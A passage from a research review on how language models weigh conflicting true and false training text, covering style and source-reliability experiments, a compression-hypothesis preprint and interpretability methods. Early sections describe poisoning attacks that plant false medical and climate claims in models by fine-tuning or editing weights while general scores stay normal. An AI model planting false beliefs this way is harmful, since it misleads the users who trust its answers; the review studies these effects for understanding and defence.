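|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.7% | 6.4% | 10.8% |
| After training on false claims | 31.4% | 41.6% | 37.8% |
| Repaired: accurate text in the prompt | 59.4% | 22.7% | 26.4% |
| Repaired: training on true claims | 59.2% | 17.6% | 22.3% |
| Repaired: unlearning the false claims | 41.1% | 11.2% | 16.9% |

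Some of the altered model's answers were easy to spot as false, such as calling global warming a hoax when asked about its causes. Others were plausible, such as stating that sea levels had risen by only 4.2 millimetres since 1993, when the real figure is about 100 millimetres.

On unrelated facts, the model's agreement with the reference answers fell by 6.8 points and its contradictions rose by 6. The researchers describe this as essentially no loss, which understates the change, though it was much smaller than on climate questions. As with the poisoned medical models, a general test could easily have missed the problem.

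*Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* shows that someone can insert false biomedical facts into a model by directly changing 1.1% of its weights, without any conflicting documents. The model kept its performance on other biomedical tasks, so an investigator can't tell from normal scores on those tasks whether a false answer came from the pretraining corpus or from a later change to the weights.

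The climate experiment gives some evidence of what happens to a model's earlier knowledge, but it can't show how much false text it takes to outweigh true text in a mixed corpus, because every climate claim in the extra training was false and the model saw those claims last. The unlearning method made the false claims less probable without teaching the model any true ones about the climate, yet agreement with true claims rose from 31% to 41%. The researchers suggest that the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. Training on true claims brought agreement almost back to its original level, but the repaired model still contradicted true claims nearly three times as often as the original had.

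## Invented biographies that contradict each other

The number of true and false statements in a corpus predicts a model's answer only if every statement has the same influence. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested whether writing style changes that influence by training a model on contradictory biographies of invented people. Because the people were invented, the model couldn't have learned anything about them beforehand, and the researchers could control how many texts supported each answer.

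### Five texts against five

With the help of GPT-4, the team made up 1,000 people and gave each a birth date, birthplace, university, major and employer. They then made a second version of each person, changing all five details. To compare newspapers with novels, they put one version into five newspaper-style texts and the other into five novel-style texts. For example, Olivia Hamilton is born in Nanjing in 2012 in a newspaper-style text and in Paris in 1803 in a novel-style one.

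The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on these texts, which means that they continued the training of a model that had already been through pretraining. After five passes through the texts, they gave the model pairs of short statements, such as "Olivia Hamilton's birthday is" followed by one date or the other. For $N$ pairs, the preference score for style $A$ over style $B$ is

$$\Pr(A,B) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\bigl[p(s_A^{(i)}) > p(s_B^{(i)})\bigr],$$

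where $p(s_A^{(i)})$ is the model's probability for the statement that matches version $A$, and the bracket counts as 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. The score is therefore the share of pairs in which version $A$ gets the higher probability. Each version has five texts, so if only the number of texts mattered, the score would be about 50%.

| Comparison (scores in %) | Birth date | Birthplace | University | Major | Employer | Average |
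|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper over novel | 80.1 | 58.2 | 62.6 | 63.7 | 55.0 | 63.9 |
| Scientific report over novel | 75.5 | 53.4 | 57.2 | 62.6 | 60.2 | 61.8 |
| Newspaper over social media | 77.6 | 58.5 | 61.3 | 53.7 | 52.5 | 60.7 |
| Correct over poor spelling | 74.5 | 66.3 | 54.4 | 48.1 | 54.0 | 59.5 |
| Scientific report over social media | 76.0 | 55.5 | 54.3 | 55.8 | 54.3 | 59.1 |
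| Newspaper against scientific report | 48.3 | 49.1 | 55.5 | 48.5 | 50.3 | 50.3 |

The model favoured formal styles over informal ones, but had no clear preference between newspapers and scientific reports, or between social media and novels (50.2%). Leaving out birth dates lowers the average for newspapers over novels from 63.9% to 59.9%, and for newspapers over social media from 60.7% to 56.5%. Li and colleagues don't explain why birth dates contribute so much to the effect. If each figure covers all 1,000 people, chance alone could move it by about 3 points, so some of the smaller differences may not be real.

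The score of 63.9% is how often the newspaper's version wins, regardless of the margin, so it isn't the probability that the model gives that version. It also doesn't show how many novel texts would outweigh five newspaper texts. Someone could find out by adding novel texts until the score fell to 50%.

The preference for newspapers over social media grew with the size of the Pythia models and reached 77.3% at 6.9 billion parameters. Two Chinese models, trained on translated biographies, scored 57.2% and 60.1%. In another test, biographies in ten styles each gave different details about the same people, and LLaMA-2 favoured the versions written like textbooks, newspapers, scientific reports and Wikipedia.

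When the researchers trained the model on one style at a time, without any contradictions, it also learned newspaper and scientific texts faster than novels and ended with higher accuracy on them. Novels may make facts harder to learn, for instance by surrounding them with more description, so these results don't show that the model treated the novels as unreliable.

### A prompt in the style of a novel

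If a model answers according to the kind of text a prompt resembles, it should give the novel's version when the prompt is written like a novel. Suppose the model associated each version only with its own style, and a prompt suggested a novel with 70% probability and a newspaper with 30%. The model would then give the novel's version a probability of 70% and the newspaper's 30%, so the novel's version would win every comparison and the newspaper's would score zero.

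Li and colleagues repeated their test with florid statements, such as one that a person "was born under the bright sky of" a city. The model still favored the newspaper's version 64.8% of the time, slightly more often than with plain statements. The score for scientific reports over novels also rose, from 61.8% to 64.2%. The score for social media against novels, where the model had no preference, changed by less than one percentage point.

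The researchers conclude that the style of the test statement has no significant effect. That is true of the averages, but the scores for individual details changed a lot. The newspaper's score against the novel fell from 80.1% to 57.0% for birth dates and rose from 63.7% to 83.5% for majors. The wording clearly mattered, though it didn't consistently favour the matching style. Each type of detail had only one florid sentence, so quirks of those sentences could explain the changes.

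This is evidence against the simple view that a prompt's style makes a model draw on documents written in that style. But a single sentence is a weak cue, and a whole page of fiction might have had more effect. The conspiracy theorist prompt that made GPT-3 less truthful contained several sample answers. It also suggested an unreliable author. Under the persona hypothesis of Joshi and colleagues, that matters more than literary style.

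### Agreement with the majority

Li and colleagues propose that models learn which features mark texts that agree with most other texts, and then learn more from new texts with those features. Newspapers mostly agree with other documents about the world, while novels often don't. To test this, the researchers needed features that had no meaning for the model before the experiment.

They began biographies with the words "According to" and the name of an invented newspaper from one of two groups, A and B. The people in the biographies were also in two sets:

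- For each person in the evidence set, one text from a group A newspaper gave one version and one from a group B newspaper gave another. Further texts without a source supported one version or the other, in ratios from 5:5 to 9:1. At 9:1, ten of the twelve texts about a person agreed with group A.
- For each person in the test set, there was one text from each group and no supporting text.

The preference score on the test set was close to 50% at 5:5 and rose as group A gained more support in the evidence set. In the 9:1 condition, it kept rising during training until it levelled off around the tenth pass through the data. Every test person had exactly one text per version, so the number of statements can't explain the result. The influence of a newspaper's statement about one person depended on whether newspapers from the same group had agreed with other texts about different people.

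The model could also learn a less obvious marker. In another version of the experiment, all the texts cited the same invented newspaper, but those in group A cited volumes numbered below 1,000 and those in group B cited higher ones. The model again favoured the group with more support.

The model represented newspapers from the same group similarly when the newspaper's name came at the start of each biography, but not when it came at the end. This is likely because a name at the end comes too late to help the model predict the biography.

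The researchers then tried to change the model's preference for newspapers over novels by adding supporting texts in a neutral style to the training data. The preference disappeared when these texts supported newspapers and novels equally, and reversed when they supported the novels 9:1.

So agreement with other texts can change a preference for a style, but it may not have created that preference. A preference that arose from easier sentences might also change under the same treatment. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't run a causal test during pretraining because it would have cost too much, and that their findings may not apply to real data.

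Fine-tuning may also differ from pretraining in how a model learns facts. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on invented biographies that didn't conflict. The models first learned how common each attribute value was overall, then stopped improving for a while, then learned facts about individuals. Fine-tuning them on new people quickly damaged what they had learned. LLaMA-2 could already recall facts when Li and colleagues began, so their experiment doesn't cover the early stages, when a model might first learn to distinguish reliable styles.

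If the hypothesis is right, agreement between sources won't always lead a model to the truth. A website that repeats popular misconceptions would gain influence on the model when most other pages repeat them too, and a specialist site that corrects them would lose influence.

### Tags that mark reliable sources

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested more directly whether a source's past reliability affects what a model later learns from it. They replaced the names of famous people with random aliases. They then fine-tuned a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights on definitions that linked aliases to people, and on separate questions and answers that gave facts about the aliases. Every definition contained one of two tags, each a random string of six characters.

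Definitions with the reliable tag agreed with the answers. For example, if one of them linked the alias "xyz" to Cleopatra, the answer to "What did xyz do?" was "queen". Definitions with the unreliable tag contradicted the answers.

In a second stage, the researchers trained the model only on definitions of new aliases, with no questions. Nothing in this stage indicated which tag was reliable, but the model later answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had the reliable tag. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later text. The model predicted both kinds of definition almost equally well, as measured by training loss, but made less use of the unreliable ones when answering questions.

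The difference was small but held up across 20 repetitions. Among Pythia models, it first became noticeable at one billion weights. When the researchers asked directly for the person behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with a new tag than on those with the reliable tag, a result that remains unexplained.

The team also made the tags less dependable. When each tag was equally likely to accompany a consistent or an inconsistent definition, the tags had no effect on the model. When the tags were right 95% of the time, an inconsistent definition with the usually reliable tag influenced the model more than a consistent definition with the usually unreliable tag. A mistake from a usually reliable source can therefore mislead a model more than the same mistake from a less reliable one.

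One possible explanation concerns gradients, the directions in which training examples push the model's weights. Let $g_d$ be the gradient for a definition and $g_q$ the gradient for a question about the same alias. Their alignment is

$$\cos(g_d, g_q) = \frac{g_d \cdot g_q}{\lVert g_d \rVert \, \lVert g_q \rVert}.$$

A higher value means learning the definition also moves the weights in a direction that helps the model answer the question. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found higher values for new definitions with the reliable tag, even before the model had trained on them. They suspect that training on small batches of examples encourages this alignment. Larger batches weakened the effect, but they also made the model worse at the whole task, so this evidence is inconclusive.

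The tag that came with a definition seems to have affected how well the model learned the fact in the first place. The model probably doesn't look up the tag when it answers. The researchers tried to recover the tag from the network's internal state during a question, using a linear classifier, but couldn't do so for definitions in their standard word order.

If writing style works the same way, this could explain why a prompt written like a novel didn't make the model give the novel's version of a biography. The model would have learned the newspaper's facts better without associating them with newspaper style, so changing the prompt's style wouldn't change which facts it gave. Neither study tested this connection.

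Word order may also have affected the results. The Pythia model had to start from the alias when answering questions, and it learned very little from definitions that gave the alias after the person's name. In the novel-style example, the date and city come before Olivia Hamilton's name, while the test statements begin with her name. If novel texts used this order more often than newspaper texts, the model would have learned their facts less well for a reason unrelated to reliability. However, the newspaper example has the same order, and each style had 50 templates, so the two styles may have differed little in word order.

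Krasheninnikov and colleagues found implicit meta-learning only in toy datasets. They warn that if it also happens with real data, conspiracy theories or common misunderstandings could gain influence because so many documents appear to support them.

### Contradictions within one document

Inconsistent training text can also affect how much a model relies on its prompt. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied this in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge* by training a small network on biographies of 50,000 invented people. They trained it from scratch so that no earlier pretraining could influence the results.

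Each training document had two paragraphs about each of three people, in random order. To predict the details in a person's first paragraph, the network had to recall them from its weights. For the second paragraph, it could also copy them from the first. After training, the network could both recall details and copy them. When a prompt contradicted what it had learned, it followed the prompt, even if it had been very confident of the stored answer.

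The researchers then replaced some details in the earlier paragraphs with random false values and left the later paragraphs unchanged. Making just 1% of these details false was enough to change the outcome. The network still followed the prompt early in training, but gradually came to favour the answers stored in its weights. Copying from the earlier paragraph could be right at most about 99% of the time, so once recall from the weights was more accurate than that, recall became the better way to predict the later paragraph.

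By the end of training, the network had become bad at using information in the prompt, even about new people who were not in its training data and for whom it had no stored answer. This decline was much smaller when some people appeared in the training data far more often than others, as they do in real text. The table shows how often the network correctly used information in the prompt about these new people.

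| False values in earlier paragraphs | All people equally frequent | Some people much more frequent |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31.5% | 84.0% |
| 5% | 16.8% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 14.1% | 57.4% |

The context remained useful for rare people, because the network couldn't recall their details reliably. When some people appeared more often than others and 1% of values were false, the network came to favour its stored answers about the most frequent people but still followed the prompt about the rarest. Similarly, Jeripity Venkata found that current models more readily accept a false document about an obscure subject than about a well-known one.

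Kim and colleagues also examined saved copies of the Pythia models from different stages of pretraining. These models too followed the prompt at first and later shifted towards their stored answers, with the largest shifting furthest. Nobody had manipulated Pythia's training data, so this similarity doesn't show that inconsistent documents caused the shift.

Training on instructions reversed the models' tendency to give their stored answer when a document contradicted it. Pythia-6.9B gave its stored answer in 87% of these conflicts before the training and in 18% afterwards. For Olmo-7B, another open model, the figure fell from 55% to 21%. A base model's resistance to false documents is therefore a poor guide to how a chatbot built from it will behave.

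These experiments concern conflicts between a network's prompt and what it learned in training. The false values were random, so no false answer about a person recurred often enough to compete with the true one in the weights. The study shows that a few contradictions can teach a network when not to rely on its prompt. It doesn't show which of two answers the network will store or state when the training data supports both well.

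### Source labels as a remedy

If models can learn how reliable a source is, developers could help by naming the source of every training document. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) tested a simple version of this idea and found that it could offset much of the harm from junk text. One-eighth of the training tokens came from useful biographies, which were repeated during training, and the rest came from junk biographies of 100 million other people, most of whom appeared at most once.

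With the junk included, the model stored up to 20 times less useful knowledge. Putting a special token at the start of every useful biography reduced this drop to a factor of two, and with three times as much training the drop disappeared. The model had to learn for itself that the texts after the token were worth storing. The junk didn't contradict the useful biographies, however, so the experiment shows that a label can help a model store facts, but doesn't show whether it helps the model choose between conflicting ones.

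In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tried labels on real web text. They put each document's web domain before its text for the first 90% of pretraining and left the domains out for the last 10%, so that the model would also work without labels. A model with 1.6 billion weights, trained this way on 160 billion tokens, matched the average benchmark score of a standard model trained on 240 billion.

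The labels also let users steer the model through the prompt. On a test of common sense, it scored 54.7% with no domain in the prompt, 53.6% with the domain of 4chan, a message board known for offensive content, and 60.9% with the domain of Factmonster, a trivia site. For a standard model, adding suitable domains to the prompts hardly changed the average score across ten benchmarks (55.7% without and 55.8% with). Naming a source in the prompt can therefore be more effective if the model saw explicit labels in training. But these benchmarks don't test facts on which the labelled sites disagree. Scrambled domain names also worked, which suggests that the labels mainly helped the model group documents by source.

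Not every label helps. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that full web addresses sped up pretraining, while quality scores and topic labels made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) later found that fine-grained quality scores can also help. In experiments with artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with labels were worse at inferring the hidden type of a text from a prompt of only a few tokens, though they caught up when the prompt was longer. This could matter in practice because many factual questions are short.

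A label could also let users check an answer. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) gives each pretraining document an identifier and trains the model to cite a supporting document's identifier with each answer. If a model cited a 2010 page for a mountain's height, a user would have a reason to look for a newer survey.

*Believe It or Not* (2025) fine-tuned models on documents that asserted false facts and included notices that the documents were false. The notices made the models less likely to accept egregious falsehoods, but not more plausible ones. When asked directly, the models could easily tell that the documents were untrustworthy. They may have accepted the plausible claims anyway because predicting the false text after a notice still lowers the training loss.

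Models make better use of a source's name when it is in the prompt. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave models conflicting information from different sources and found that they consistently favoured the more credible sources. Those prompts put the source's name right next to the claim. When a model has learned conflicting claims in training, it may have learned a claim without retaining its source.

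## Mathematical problems taught with right and wrong answers

The studies of contradictory biographies gave each invented person either random false details or one complete rival version, but none compared the two kinds of error directly. The comparison is easy to set up in mathematics, because a program can produce wrong answers at random or by applying the same mistaken rule every time. Konstantin Krestnikov made this comparison in the preprint *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, training small models from scratch on problems with both right and wrong solutions.

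The first version concluded that training favours whichever set of answers is simpler to describe, true or false. The current version withdraws part of that conclusion, mainly because the original test overstated the models' preference for right answers.

### Random slips and one consistent mistake

The main corpus has 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each appears once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one. For example, the correct solution simplifies $3(2x+5) - 4x$ to $2x+15$. In the random condition, a program changes a step to a plausible but incorrect result, so the wrong solution might end with $2x+11$. In the consistent condition, the wrong solutions to all problems of the same type contain the same mistake. If the mistake is to multiply only the first term in a bracket, the wrong solution to this problem ends with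 $2x+5$. A model can learn this wrong method as a rule.

Right and wrong solutions are equally common and have the same format. The models in the main experiments have 3.5 million to 86 million weights, so the largest has about an eightieth as many as LLaMA-2-7B.

### How frequency can look like a preference for truth

The first version used a pairwise test, which counted how often the model assigned a higher probability to a problem's correct solution than to a single wrong one. Li and colleagues scored their newspapers and novels the same way.

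Suppose that half the texts about a problem are right and that the wrong half splits evenly over five answers. A model that matches these frequencies gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong answer 0.1, so the right answer is more probable in every pair. If all the wrong texts agree, both answers have a probability of 0.5 and they tie. The pairwise test would therefore show a large difference between random and consistent errors even in a model that only reproduced frequencies, without favoring correct answers.

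The current version instead uses what Krestnikov calls the aggregate share:

$$\text{aggregate share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_j P(\text{wrong}_j)}.$$

The sum covers every wrong answer that the error program could have produced for the problem. In the example, the share is $0.5/(0.5 + 5 \times 0.1)$, or 50%, and it is still 50% if all the wrong texts give the same answer. A value above 50% means that the model gives the right answer more often than it appears in the texts.

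The measure is biased downward for weak models, which give some probability to wrong answers because they can't do the calculation. To estimate this bias, Krestnikov trained models on a corpus without errors, where the share should be 100%. The share was 99.7% with 86 million weights but 64.1% with 3.5 million.

### Results with 86 million weights

After training on random errors, the largest models had an aggregate share of 59.0%, 9 points above chance. The pairwise test, which is a worse measure, gave 87.4% on the same problems, 37 points above chance. After training on a consistent rule, the aggregate share was 48.8%, close to a tie.

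Krestnikov also trained models on a second corpus, in which each problem appears only once, with either a right or a wrong solution. The table gives the overall share of right answers in both corpora.

| Training text | 3.5M weights | 12M | 26M | 86M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both solutions to each problem, random errors | 18.6% | 31.6% | 44.1% | 59.0% |
| One solution to each problem, random errors | 50.2% | 57.6% | 59.0% | 59.4% |
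| One solution to each problem, consistent rule | 47.3% | 49.2% | 50.0% | 50.1% |

The measure is most biased in small models, so the low values in the first row don't show that these models prefer errors. At 86 million weights, the second corpus gives almost the same result as the first, so the 59% is less likely to depend on one particular arrangement of the texts.

But the 59.0% comes from problems in the training corpus. On problems the models hadn't seen, models of the same size gave right answers only 45.5% of the time when the errors were random. Models trained on error-free text scored 91.0% on these problems, so the bias is large enough to hide a modest preference. Two larger models with a newer design, Qwen3, scored above 50%, at 56.8% with 418 million weights and 54.9% with 474 million. A model of the older design with 413 million weights averaged 51.2%, which is inconclusive.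 When the errors followed a consistent rule, the share of right answers on unseen problems stayed within about 2.5 percentage points of 50% at every size.

Another possible problem, which training on error-free text can't reveal, is that the formula ignores solutions that are neither correct nor on the list of possible errors. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 50%, the listed errors 35% and other wrong answers 15%, its aggregate share is 59%, even though 50% matches the right answer's frequency in the training data. This problem is more likely with random errors, because the model has to learn a whole range of wrong answers and may get the range wrong. Measuring the total probability of unlisted wrong answers would show whether this matters.

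The models' own solutions differed more clearly. Under greedy decoding, the largest models solved about 53% of 500 test problems after training on random errors, and about 36% after training on errors that followed a consistent rule. On factoring problems, the figures were 70% and 38%. The models trained on random errors got none of the multi-step arithmetic right, so the contradictions weren't the only source of mistakes.

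Frequency matching would produce a gap like this even if the model had no preference for truth. As with popular misconceptions, greedy decoding is less likely to return a wrong answer when the errors in the training data differ from one another than when they agree.

### When most of the solutions are wrong

When the wrong solutions follow one rule, the balance of right and wrong solutions strongly affects which answer the models favor. Krestnikov varied this balance in models with 3.5 million weights, using the corpus with one solution per problem. When 60% of the solutions were wrong, the models gave the false answer a higher probability in 72% of pairs. This rose to 85% when 70% were wrong and 90% when 80% were wrong. The pairwise test is fair here because each problem has only one possible wrong answer.

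A model that matched frequencies perfectly would prefer the false answer in every pair once false answers were in the majority. The small models were less precise. A 60% majority gives log-odds of only about 0.4, which ordinary variation between problems can reverse, while an 80% majority gives about 1.4, which is harder to reverse. The results are what we would expect if the models followed the majority with some error on each problem.

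Random errors had a weaker effect. In this test, the largest models learned from one right solution to each problem and one, two or four wrong ones.

| Wrong solutions per right one | Right answer's share under frequency matching | Measured share | Measured share, answers of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% | 57.3% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% | 31.4% |

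The last column leaves out problems where the right and wrong solutions differ in length, since shorter texts tend to have a higher probability. In every case, right answers received a higher probability than their frequency in the training data, and the difference didn't shrink as errors became more common. But when there were four wrong solutions for each right one, the wrong answers together still received most of the probability.

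The right answer can still be the most probable single answer in that situation. If a share $r$ of the texts is right and the rest divide evenly over $n$ wrong answers, the right answer leads when

$$r > \frac{1-r}{n}.$$

With four wrong solutions to one right one, $r$ is 0.2, and the right answer leads if there are more than four different wrong answers. With 90% of the solutions wrong, it leads if there are more than nine. The first version of the paper reported that right answers won 67% of pairs at this error rate, and described this as a preference for truth that persists when correct text is rare. The figure fell to 59.9% on re-evaluation, and the current version no longer counts it as evidence of a preference.

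### The compression hypothesis

Krestnikov designed these experiments to test an idea about compression. If a model gives a text probability $p$, the text can be encoded in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a lower training loss means a shorter encoding. *Learning Is Forgetting; LLM Training as Lossy Compression* applies a related idea to language models in general and reports that pretraining brings them close to a theoretical limit on compression. This result does not establish which of two competing answers a model will favour.

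For a corpus with right and wrong solutions, the total length of an idealised encoding is

$$L(T_1) + L(T_2) + L(z_1, \dots, z_n) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} L(a_i \mid T_{z_i}).$$

Here $T_1$ is the correct set of rules, $T_2$ is the source of the wrong answers, $z_i$ records which of the two produced solution $i$, and $a_i$ is the answer. The correct rules are short. Random errors follow no rule, so the encoding must list them one by one, but a consistent mistake takes up as little space as the correct method. The hypothesis is that models favour the set of answers with the shorter description. They would then prefer correct answers when the errors are random, but have no preference when the errors follow a consistent rule.

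This doesn't follow from the training loss alone. When half the solutions are right, a model with the lowest possible loss gives the right answer a probability of 50%, however complicated the wrong answers are, just as it gave Canberra 90% when that was the answer in 900 of 1,000 documents. The hypothesis therefore concerns models that haven't reached that loss, perhaps because they have too little capacity or training to learn both sets of answers equally well.

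It also predicts that right answers will have an advantage when a program picks one of several wrong rules at random for each wrong solution. Each rule is short, but the encoding must also record which one applies, which takes $\log_2 N$ bits for $N$ rules, or 1 bit for two rules and 3.3 bits for ten. A single wrong rule doesn't require these extra bits, so it shouldn't give right answers the same advantage.

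The first version reported this as its most revealing result. The aggregate share supports a different conclusion, as these figures for models with 3.5 million weights show.

| Number of wrong rules | Right answer wins the pair | Aggregate share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 78% | 47.8% |
| 3 | 83% | 41.8% |
| 5 | 85% | 41.9% |
| 10 | 88% | 38.7% |

Adding a second wrong rule halves the frequency of each wrong answer, so the right answer starts to be preferred in paired comparisons without becoming more probable overall. The later fall in the share may be partly due to the measure's bias in small models, which grows with the number of wrong answers.

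A further experiment compared four kinds of wrong answers, each needing a longer description than the one before, starting with a single rule. In the largest models, the right answers' aggregate share of the probability was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%, so making the wrong answers more complex did not increase it. With the single rule, right answers received more than half of the probability at every model size, from 62.6% in the smallest models to 55.6% in the largest. This is the one exception to the finding that a consistent rule produces a tie. One possible explanation is that the rule, though consistent, was harder to learn than the correct method, which would fit the smaller advantage in larger models.

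Krestnikov withdrew the claim about two wrong rules and the broader claim that the preference for truth grows steadily as errors become harder to compress. The first version had also found a correlation of 0.68 between the results of the pairwise test and how much better gzip, a common file-compression program, compressed the right solutions than the wrong ones. This no longer counts as evidence, because adding more wrong rules both makes the text more varied and raises the pairwise score, so the two measures would be correlated in any case.

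Publishing these corrections makes the current version more credible, and others can check its code and results from individual runs. But it is a preprint by a single author, most conditions have only two to four runs, and a change of measure has already overturned some of its main claims. The near tie with a consistent rule is the most secure result because it appears in both corpora and several model sizes, and having only one wrong answer avoids the counting problem. The 9-point preference against random errors needs an independent test.

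### Wrong answers that follow a hidden rule

One later experiment gives the compression hypothesis some support. The correct answer to each problem is a product, $ab$, and the wrong answer adds a number from a fixed table of ten:

$$\text{wrong answer} = ab + T[s(p) \bmod 10].$$

The selector $s(p)$ determines which of the ten numbers applies to problem $p$. In the learnable version, it depends on one digit of the problem. For instance, if that digit is 3 and the third entry in the table is 20 (an invented value), the wrong answer to $13 \times 4$ is $52 + 20 = 72$. A model that learns the pattern can predict the wrong answer to a problem it has never seen. In the comparison condition, the errors are random, so there is no pattern to learn.

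For models with 474 million weights, the aggregate share of the right answers was 54.9% after training on random errors and 43.4% after training on the learnable pattern. When the selector depended on two or three digits, the models learned it less well and the share returned to about 50%. The hypothesis predicts these results if a model gives more support to wrong answers once it can predict them.

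The 43.4% doesn't establish that the models preferred the false answers, though. A share below 50% can also mean that a model is less able to calculate the right answer. The two conditions used different problems of the same kinds, so the models may have been better at the calculation in one condition than in the other.

A second measurement compares the right answer with only the wrong answer the selector picks. The right answer received 65.1% of the probability given to these two. If both averages applied to a single problem, the right answer would have about 43% of the counted probability, the selected wrong answer about 23%, and all the other wrong answers about 33%. A model that had fully learned the false pattern would concentrate its probability on the selected answer, so these models had learned it only in part.

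Krestnikov repeated the experiment with models of up to 3.08 billion weights, trained on less than half of the available text, but did not determine the cause. Training both groups on the same problems, changing only the wrong answers, would rule out one of the two explanations.

### Wikipedia paragraphs with changed names

To test ordinary text, Krestnikov took 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs and replaced the names of people, places and organisations, along with dates and numbers. In the random condition, each name was replaced with a random one of the same type. In the consistent condition, replacements followed a fixed list, so France always became Japan and Paris always became Tokyo. The models trained on an equal mix of original and altered text.

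The largest models chose the original paragraph over one with random replacements in 71.4% of pairs, and over one with consistent replacements in 45.9%. The 71.4% figure does not show whether the models prefer truth. There are so many possible random replacements that each altered paragraph is extremely rare, so a model that matched frequencies would choose the original in nearly every pair. The first version presented these results as evidence that the mathematical result carried over to facts, but the current version does not interpret the 71.4% figure.

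The aggregate share did not fix the test. Paragraphs with a single changed name had an average of 2,764 possible false versions. Models trained only on unaltered Wikipedia text should have scored close to 100%, but they scored between 1.7% and 5.6%, because the small probabilities of thousands of wrong names added up to more than the probability of the right one. For consistent replacements, the average was 52.4%, again close to a tie, but only 25 paragraphs had original and false versions of equal length.

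The consistent replacements are also an odd model of a factual error. If Japan replaces France and Tokyo replaces Paris, "Paris is the capital of France" becomes "Tokyo is the capital of Japan", which is true. Someone who thinks Sydney is Australia's capital has one name wrong but doesn't change other facts to match.

### From calculations to capitals

The right answer to a mathematical problem follows from the question, so a model that has learned to multiply out brackets can solve a problem that isn't in its training text. Every correct solution in that text helps it learn the method. But a model can't work out the capital of Australia from the country's name. It has to store "Canberra" individually, and storing the wrong answer, "Sydney", takes about as much space. A model also has to store either published height of Mount Bartle Frere individually, and both take about the same space.

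If the compression hypothesis is right, the correct answer to such a question therefore has no built-in advantage over a single competing answer. The model would favor whichever appeared more often in training, and neither if they were equally common. Scattered errors would still do less harm than errors that agree. This requires only that the model match the frequencies of answers in its training data, so it doesn't depend on the disputed 9-point preference.

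Mistakes about capitals can also follow a rule. The rule "the capital is the largest city" wrongly gives Sydney for Australia and Toronto for Canada, and it is simpler than a list of capitals. But it also gives the right answer for France and Japan, so true statements would help a model learn it. In the mathematical corpora, by contrast, only wrong solutions supported each wrong rule.

Facts are connected to one another in ways that the mathematical problems mostly weren't. A document that calls Sydney the capital of Australia conflicts with documents about where the federal parliament meets and which territory contains the capital. In one experiment, Krestnikov added similar connections to the consistent condition, using steps that checked a result against another kind of mathematics. The right solution's success rate in pairs rose from 47.2% to 70.9% in the smallest models and from 51.4%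 to 60.5% in the largest. He didn't measure the aggregate share, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement was real.

Models might also learn which answer is true from the statements around it. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer network on text in which true statements tend to appear with other true ones, and false with false. An earlier true statement makes another more likely, so distinguishing true from false lowers the training loss, and the network developed an internal distinction between them. A model could use the same kind of clue for facts it can't calculate, which would fit the persona hypothesis of Joshi and colleagues.

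## Where in the network two stored answers compete

A model's output shows how probable each answer is, but not how the network arrived at those probabilities. To find that out, researchers read and change the numbers the network computes while it processes a prompt.

### The logit lens and activation patching

A language model processes text in a series of layers. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion weights, has 48 of them. At each position in the text, the network keeps a list of numbers, its running internal state, and every layer adds something to it. If $x^{l}$ is the state after layer $l$, then

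$$x^{l} = x^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l}.$$

The term $a^l$ comes from the layer's attention heads, units that bring information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. For example, *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes two heads in the smallest version of GPT-2 that carry a country's name to the position where the model predicts the capital. The term $m^l$ comes from a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. Earlier research suggests that these blocks store much of a model's knowledge.

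After the last layer, the network multiplies the state by a fixed matrix $W_U$, which gives every token a score called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. The logit lens applies this final step to an earlier layer:

$$P^{l} = \text{softmax}\bigl(W_U \,\text{norm}(x^{l})\bigr).$$

Here "norm" rescales the state and "softmax" turns scores into probabilities. The result is the provisional answer the model would give if it stopped at layer $l$.

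These readings are least reliable in the early layers, where the state isn't yet in the format that $W_U$ decodes. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that for two models, the top reading in more than half the layers was often just the input token. The tuned lens reduces this problem by training a small correction for each layer. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that even an accurate reading has limits, because later layers can overwrite the top token and the model can use information that never appears as a top token.

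Activation patching tests cause and effect. A researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves an internal value, such as whatever the attention heads in layer 43 added. The researcher then runs the model on a second prompt, puts the saved value in place of the new one, and lets the later layers continue from there. The effect on an answer $t$ is

$$\Delta_t = P'_t - P_t,$$

where $P_t$ is the answer's probability in the normal run and $P'_t$ its probability in the patched run. If the model now gives a different answer, the replaced value had enough influence to change it.

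### People with two universities

*Where Knowledge Collides* used both tools to study contradictions that the researchers had taught the models. The researchers invented 2,000 people. Half had a single biography, and the other half had two that disagreed about a university or an employer. For example, Niels Cavalli attends the University of Ukopnwm in one biography and the University of Ohfgrgr in the other. The university names are random strings that begin with different tokens, so the researchers could follow the two answers by tracking "Uk" and "Oh".

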